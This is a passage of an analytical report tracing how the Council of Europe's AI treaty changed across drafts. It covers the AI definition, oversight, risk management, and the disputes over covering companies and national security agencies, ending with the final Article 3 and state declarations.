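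### Changes that are neither stronger nor weaker

The definition of an AI system changed three times, and the final version was close to the first. The June 2022 definition described a machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. In January 2023 Schneider switched to an "algorithmic system" that performs functions associated with human intelligence, "as defined herein and in the domestic law of each Party". The reference to domestic law could have let a government limit the treaty's scope by defining AI narrowly in its own law, and he removed it in July.

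In December the committee adopted wording that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had agreed on 8 November. Under this wording, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The explanatory report justifies the choice by saying that countries need common terms. The change addressed Global Partners Digital's criticism that the January definition diverged from those of the OECD and the AI Act. The eleven organisations did not get the definition they had asked for, which would have covered all algorithmic systems used in decisions about people. The explanatory report instead contrasts AI with simpler software that follows rules written entirely by humans.

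Less visibly, the draft also lost its definitions of an AI "provider", "user" and "subject" in July. These had identified who owed the duties and who held the rights.

The July draft replaced "national supervisory authorities" with "effective mechanisms". This weakened the protection in one respect, since a mechanism need not be a dedicated regulator, but it also broadened the oversight. The authorities in the first two drafts supervised only the rules on risk assessment, while the mechanisms oversee compliance with the whole convention. They must still be independent and impartial, and they must have the "necessary powers, expertise and resources", where the earlier drafts had provided for resources and trained staff. Global Partners Digital had complained in April 2023 that the draft did not provide for cooperation with national human rights bodies. Article 25 of the July draft added this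 cooperation, "where practicable", and it stayed in the final text.

### What the drafts gained

Risk management is the clearest case of a protection that became stronger in the middle of the negotiation. The zero draft provided for a binding method for assessing risk, but the appendix meant to set it out contained only the words "Under development". The January draft dropped the common method and required states to give "effective guidance" to those who build and use AI. Its Article 25 also obliged states to ensure that providers and users reduced risks and kept records.

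The July draft went well beyond this. States would have to require documentation, monitoring of harm, publication of risk information where appropriate and, "if appropriate", testing before first use. Most of these requirements survived the bracketing in the December draft. The final Article 16 keeps documentation and monitoring, and extends testing to significantly modified systems. It drops the publication requirement, which the eleven organisations had wanted to strengthen into a mandatory public register.

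The wording on risk measures improved after the committee had finished. In the version that the Council of Europe sent to its Parliamentary Assembly in March 2024, risk measures "should" have the listed features. The adopted treaty omits "should", so the "shall" at the start of the sentence also applies to the list.

The second reading produced three new proposals, all in brackets in December:

- Article 19, on protecting whistleblowers, did not survive.
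- Article 7(2), on detecting AI-generated content, became part of the final Article 8, which requires transparency measures that cover "the identification of content generated by artificial intelligence systems".
- Article 14(c), on complaints, is now Article 14(2)(c) and gives people "an effective possibility" to complain to the competent authorities.

The December draft also restored a separate article on human dignity and individual autonomy, which Schneider had reduced in July to a mention in the statement of purpose. The last reading added a duty that was in none of the four earlier drafts. Article 24 requires each state to report on what it has done to apply the treaty, first within two years of joining and then periodically.

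"Significantly weakened" is therefore a fair comparison of the last text with the first on bans, human review, safety and the environment. But it is misleading as a description of how the provisions changed between drafts, because several regained strength before being weakened again, and a few ended up stronger than they began.

### How the negotiators explain it

Jasper Finke, who headed the German delegation, defended the general wording while speaking in a personal capacity at a EuroDIG session, automatically transcribed as *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025). He said the committee had roughly a year and a half, while the AI Act was unfinished and the technology kept changing. "If you want to be more specific, you need more time," he said. Without that time, he argued, negotiators have to rely on abstract principles, which national legislators and the committee itself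 can later make specific.

The pressure was real, but it explains the change to the biometric ban better than the changes to the health article and the right to human review. Agreeing on exceptions to the ban would surely have taken months. The health article was one sentence long and already free of brackets, and the right to human review had been in two drafts before it disappeared.

Mario Hernández Ramos's explanation is that some governments wanted national rules first. This fits the removal of the right to human review fairly well, since a government without an AI law would have had to create that right from scratch. It explains the final wording on health less well, because a government hardly needs a detailed national law to meet a duty to take unspecified measures.

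Hernández Ramos also made a more positive case for general principles. He said it is easier to recognise a particular deepfake than to write a rule for all of them, and judges can apply a binding principle case by case. That works where courts are willing to apply the treaty and the principle is firm enough to decide the matter. "Ensure accountability" may be firm enough, but "promote the reliability" of AI systems, "as appropriate", gives a judge very little to enforce.

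Finke, who also cited the schedule, said that "if you take a global approach, more diverse interests have to be accommodated", and gave this as a reason why the negotiations had begun with principles.

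## Whether the treaty should bind companies and security agencies

The article on scope was the "most challenging and disputed provision throughout the negotiations", according to a report by the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. The article determines whose use of AI a state must regulate, so every other protection in the treaty depends on it. States disagreed about whether the treaty should bind companies and whether it should bind security agencies, and they divided differently on the two questions.

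A supermarket chain might use an AI system to sort job applications, and the system might reject a woman's application before anyone has read it. No draft put duties on the chain itself, because the treaty binds only states, but the drafts differ in what her government would have to do about the chain.

### The scope article up to July 2023

Article 4 of the Council of Europe's zero draft applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" and excluded only national defence. It therefore covered intelligence services, although Article 8 let states restrict the procedural rights, such as human review, where this was necessary and proportionate for national security.

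The January 2023 draft, in the Dutch government's copy, kept both rules but treated companies and public bodies differently. Public authorities had their own chapter. For companies, Article 8 listed essential areas, including employment, in which AI had to comply with existing law "insofar as these require relevant public and private actors to respect human rights". If the applicant's country had a strong discrimination law for employers, the state had to make sure the chain's system complied with it. Without such a law, Article 8 gave her little protection, though she would still have had the right to human review if the rejection affected her human rights.

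The United States proposed its opt-in at the plenary that ended on 2 June 2023. Schneider left it out of the text he issued five weeks later, which is evidence against the charge that he favoured the American side. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's July draft covered any AI system that could interfere with human rights, whoever ran it. The only exemption was for research, provided nobody tested or used the system in ways that could cause such interference.

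The July article also dropped the exclusion for defence. Schneider instead listed security and defence as grounds for exceptions, but only to the principles in Chapter III. The duties on remedies and risk assessment had no stated exception for armies or intelligence services. Read literally, this draft had the widest scope of any. In practice it would hardly have applied to the armed forces, because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside the organisation's remit.

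### The options of December 2023

By December, the committee had replaced Schneider's article with three options, which the Council of Europe's December draft sets out in full.

| Option | Rule for companies | What the state would owe the applicant | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same as for public bodies | The same protection as if a ministry had rejected her | Exempt unless testing or use could interfere with rights |
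| B | "Appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention" | Some action towards that protection, in a form the state chooses | Similar to A, with a rival proposal to include research |
| C | Steps to "address progressively risks and impacts" | Some action over time, with no deadline | Free to proceed if it complies with domestic law |

Option C has the same opening paragraph as Option A, which covers everyone, but two clauses for a later chapter narrow it. States would have to take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" for public bodies, but would only have to make progress in the case of companies.

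The draft also had four competing clauses on national security. Suppose an intelligence service buys the same software to vet its recruits:

- **Options A and A2** would free the state from applying the treaty where the service was protecting "essential" security interests, if it acted consistently with international law.
- **Option B** would leave the state free to take whatever measures "it determines are necessary", consistent with its international obligations. The government would judge the necessity itself.
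- **Option C** would keep the service within the treaty. The state could restrict particular provisions, but only where the activity was necessary to protect essential security interests.

Option C was the strictest. A separate proposal excluded national defence entirely, and nobody had tabled an alternative to it.

### The opt-in and the opt-out

Under the American proposal, which Euractiv reported in June 2023, the treaty would cover AI used by or for the state. Beyond that, each government could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction". Euractiv pointed out that treaties normally apply in full unless states opt out. An opt-in would spare a government the embarrassment of publicly exempting its companies. An insider later similarly told Swissinfo that the United States "would have to come clean" under an opt-out.

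Hoxtell (2025) adds a legal reason why the Biden administration could accept binding rules for government AI but not for private companies. Without an AI law from Congress, it could act only through existing powers, which largely reached federal agencies and their contractors. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, his report for the think tank Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), draws on seven interviews, mostly with people who took part in the talks.

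Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the European Commission objected that the opt-in would weaken human rights protection in the private sector and conflict with international law. The Commission offered an opt-out as a concession. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports that the January 2024 plenary reached no decision. Akin Gump wrote that settling the matter before March was now largely up to the EU and the United States.

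As Swissinfo described the proposals at that stage, the opt-out version would bind states for both the public and private sectors, but a state could exempt companies temporarily, with a review after a few years. Under the opt-in version, states would only "seek to ensure" adequate measures for companies. The applicant would therefore have full protection by default under the opt-out, unless her government had exempted companies, but would have it under the opt-in only if her government had chosen to provide it.

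The Swiss delegation preferred the opt-in, so Schneider's own government sided with the United States on this point. American lobby groups wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken on 24 January to oppose any binding standards for private industry. Another letter to Blinken, which the Assembly's report quotes, argued that the United States should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards.

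Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom still backed the American position in the last week of talks, according to CADE. That week Politico accused the Council of Europe of making "a mockery" of the treaty, in a headline listed in Hoxtell's references.

The EU's resistance had limits. Hoxtell names the Commission and eight member states, including Germany, France and Spain, among those that put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. With the AI Act covering companies within the EU, the EU could give way without losing much.

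### Tradition and its critics

Swissinfo reported that Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom argued that conventions of this kind traditionally protect people against the state, not against private parties. Schneider made a milder version of this argument to ANSA in February 2024, saying the debate was about "how far Parties can be legally obliged to take specific measures" to regulate companies, and how much to leave to their discretion. He repeated his point from Kyoto that countries regulate companies differently, and added that the treaty, unlike the AI Act, was addressed only to states.

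Schneider was right that the treaty addresses states, but such a treaty can still require them to regulate employers. The appeal to tradition is weaker for the United Kingdom than for Canada, Japan and the United States, because only the United Kingdom is subject to the European Court of Human Rights. As the Assembly's report notes, that court's case law already obliges member states to protect people from abuses by private actors.

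Others argued that the treaty should cover companies. Hickok and Shattuck (2024) wrote in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* that the challenges were "clearest in the private sector" and gave hiring, credit and healthcare as examples. Marc Rotenberg of CAIDP told Swissinfo that private companies pose the greatest threat in AI. A rejected job applicant has the same grievance whether the employer is private or public. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected that a treaty limited to public bodies would contradict the ministers' request for an instrument "of a transversal character".

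The best argument for the American position is probably that a government should not promise laws its parliament may refuse to pass. But an opt-out would also have met that concern, because the United States could have used it to exempt its companies. Unlike an opt-in, an opt-out would have covered other states fully by default and required the United States to announce its exemption.

### Who wanted security agencies left out

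Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, though critics tend to blame the United States for the treaty's weak points. The officials reasoned that any government could later apply to join, and that duties on security agencies would keep out states such as China if they refused to accept them. They also thought democracies should not exempt themselves from a possible global standard.

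The Commission could not agree to include national security because EU governments had given it no mandate to do so. Those governments regard security as a national responsibility and had insisted on excluding it from the AI Act as well. Hoxtell attributes this account to a government participant, a civil society representative and a Commission official. It also fits Digital Watch's report from January 2024 that the Commission supported excluding systems developed exclusively for security and defence.

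Asked about the exemption, Schneider told ANSA that such clauses were "sensitive but sometimes necessary - even in democratic societies". That is a fair general point, but his own July draft had dealt with security through restrictions rather than an exemption.

Civil society groups wanted to keep that approach. ARTICLE 19's coalition letter, *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, rejected any "blanket exemption" for security and defence. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state limit certain rights for national security but still binds its security agencies. The Conference of INGOs added that if the AI treaty creates no new rights, as its drafters say, it places no new burden on security agencies that they need protection from. This is a strong argument,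 although the treaty adds procedural duties, such as documenting and monitoring risks, that an intelligence service might well resist.

### Article 3 of the final text

Article 3(1)(a) of the final text requires each state to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says these private actors include government contractors and private providers of public services. If the supermarket chain's software supplier also screened applicants for a city council, the treaty would apply in full to that work.

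Article 3(1)(b) deals with all other private activity. The state must "address risks and impacts" from it in line with the treaty's object and purpose. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's main duties, to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time.

According to the explanatory report, acknowledging a risk is not enough, but voluntary measures can count. The applicant's government might therefore comply by promoting a voluntary code on fair recruitment. It could not use the clause to escape its other human rights obligations, and it would have to report on what it had done.

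Hoxtell calls this an opt-in. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, makes the same point in GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first "binding" treaty on AI* and concludes that the treaty is not especially binding. The Council of Europe instead describes "two ways of complying". "Opt-in" is accurate for the treaty's detailed duties, which apply to companies only if a state chooses to apply them. But the final text does not let states leave companies out altogether, which the June 2023 proposal quoted by Euractiv would have allowed. The final text is closest to December's Option B, with a compulsory declaration that Hoxtell credits to the Commission.

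Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. Three of the four December wordings had limited the exemption to "essential" interests and applied it only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and changes "if" to "with the understanding that", which reads more like an assumption than a condition.

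The national security exemption covers private contractors as well as agencies. It covers ordinary police work only when national security is at stake, so the broad carve-out for law enforcement that Digital Watch reported in January 2024 is not in the final text.

Article 3(3) exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3(4) unconditionally excludes national defence, in words taken from the Council of Europe's statute. Reiners said Israel's participation was unsurprising because the treaty would not cover its use of AI in Gaza. If so, the late bargaining contributed little to that gap, because the first draft already excluded defence.

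### Objections and declarations

Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, the Icelandic parliamentarian who wrote the Assembly's report, complained that the drafting group had settled the rule on companies so late that the plenary had no time to debate it. She preferred Option A but could have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions. She thought reopening the rule was unrealistic, so her draft opinion only expressed regret at a "significant loophole". The Assembly then called on member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it, as Digital Watch records.

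Ævarsdóttir refused to compromise on security. She proposed deleting the defence exclusion and replacing the security exemption with a clause very close to December's Option C. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also asked for changes to the security exemption and to the treatment of companies, according to ANSA's *Council of Europe adopts first AI treaty*. The ministers did not change either one.

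ANSA reports that the Council of Europe defended the flexibility on companies by pointing to different legal systems, much as Schneider had. That defence would not work for the security exemption, because the EU governments that insisted on it all share one human rights court.

Hoxtell argued in November 2025 that the two compromises leave gaps "precisely where the most rights-sensitive applications of AI lie", though they made the treaty acceptable to more states. A later policy brief, GPPi (2026), calls both compromises "politically necessary". This is plausible for the compromise on companies, given the American position. If Hoxtell's account of the talks is right, the security exemption was necessary mainly to satisfy EU governments and did little to bring in the United States.

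The Dutch Treaty Database lists three declarations on companies, the latest from May 2026:

- **Norway** declared in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- **Ukraine** chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025 and did not name any.
- **The EU** declared in May 2026 that it would apply the same chapters to companies by implementing the AI Act.

Ævarsdóttir had expected every member state of the Council of Europe to choose full application, but Ukraine has already chosen otherwise. Its declaration also shows how little a state needs to disclose. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, the main supporters of the opt-in, made no declaration when they signed. They can wait until they ratify to say what they would do about companies.
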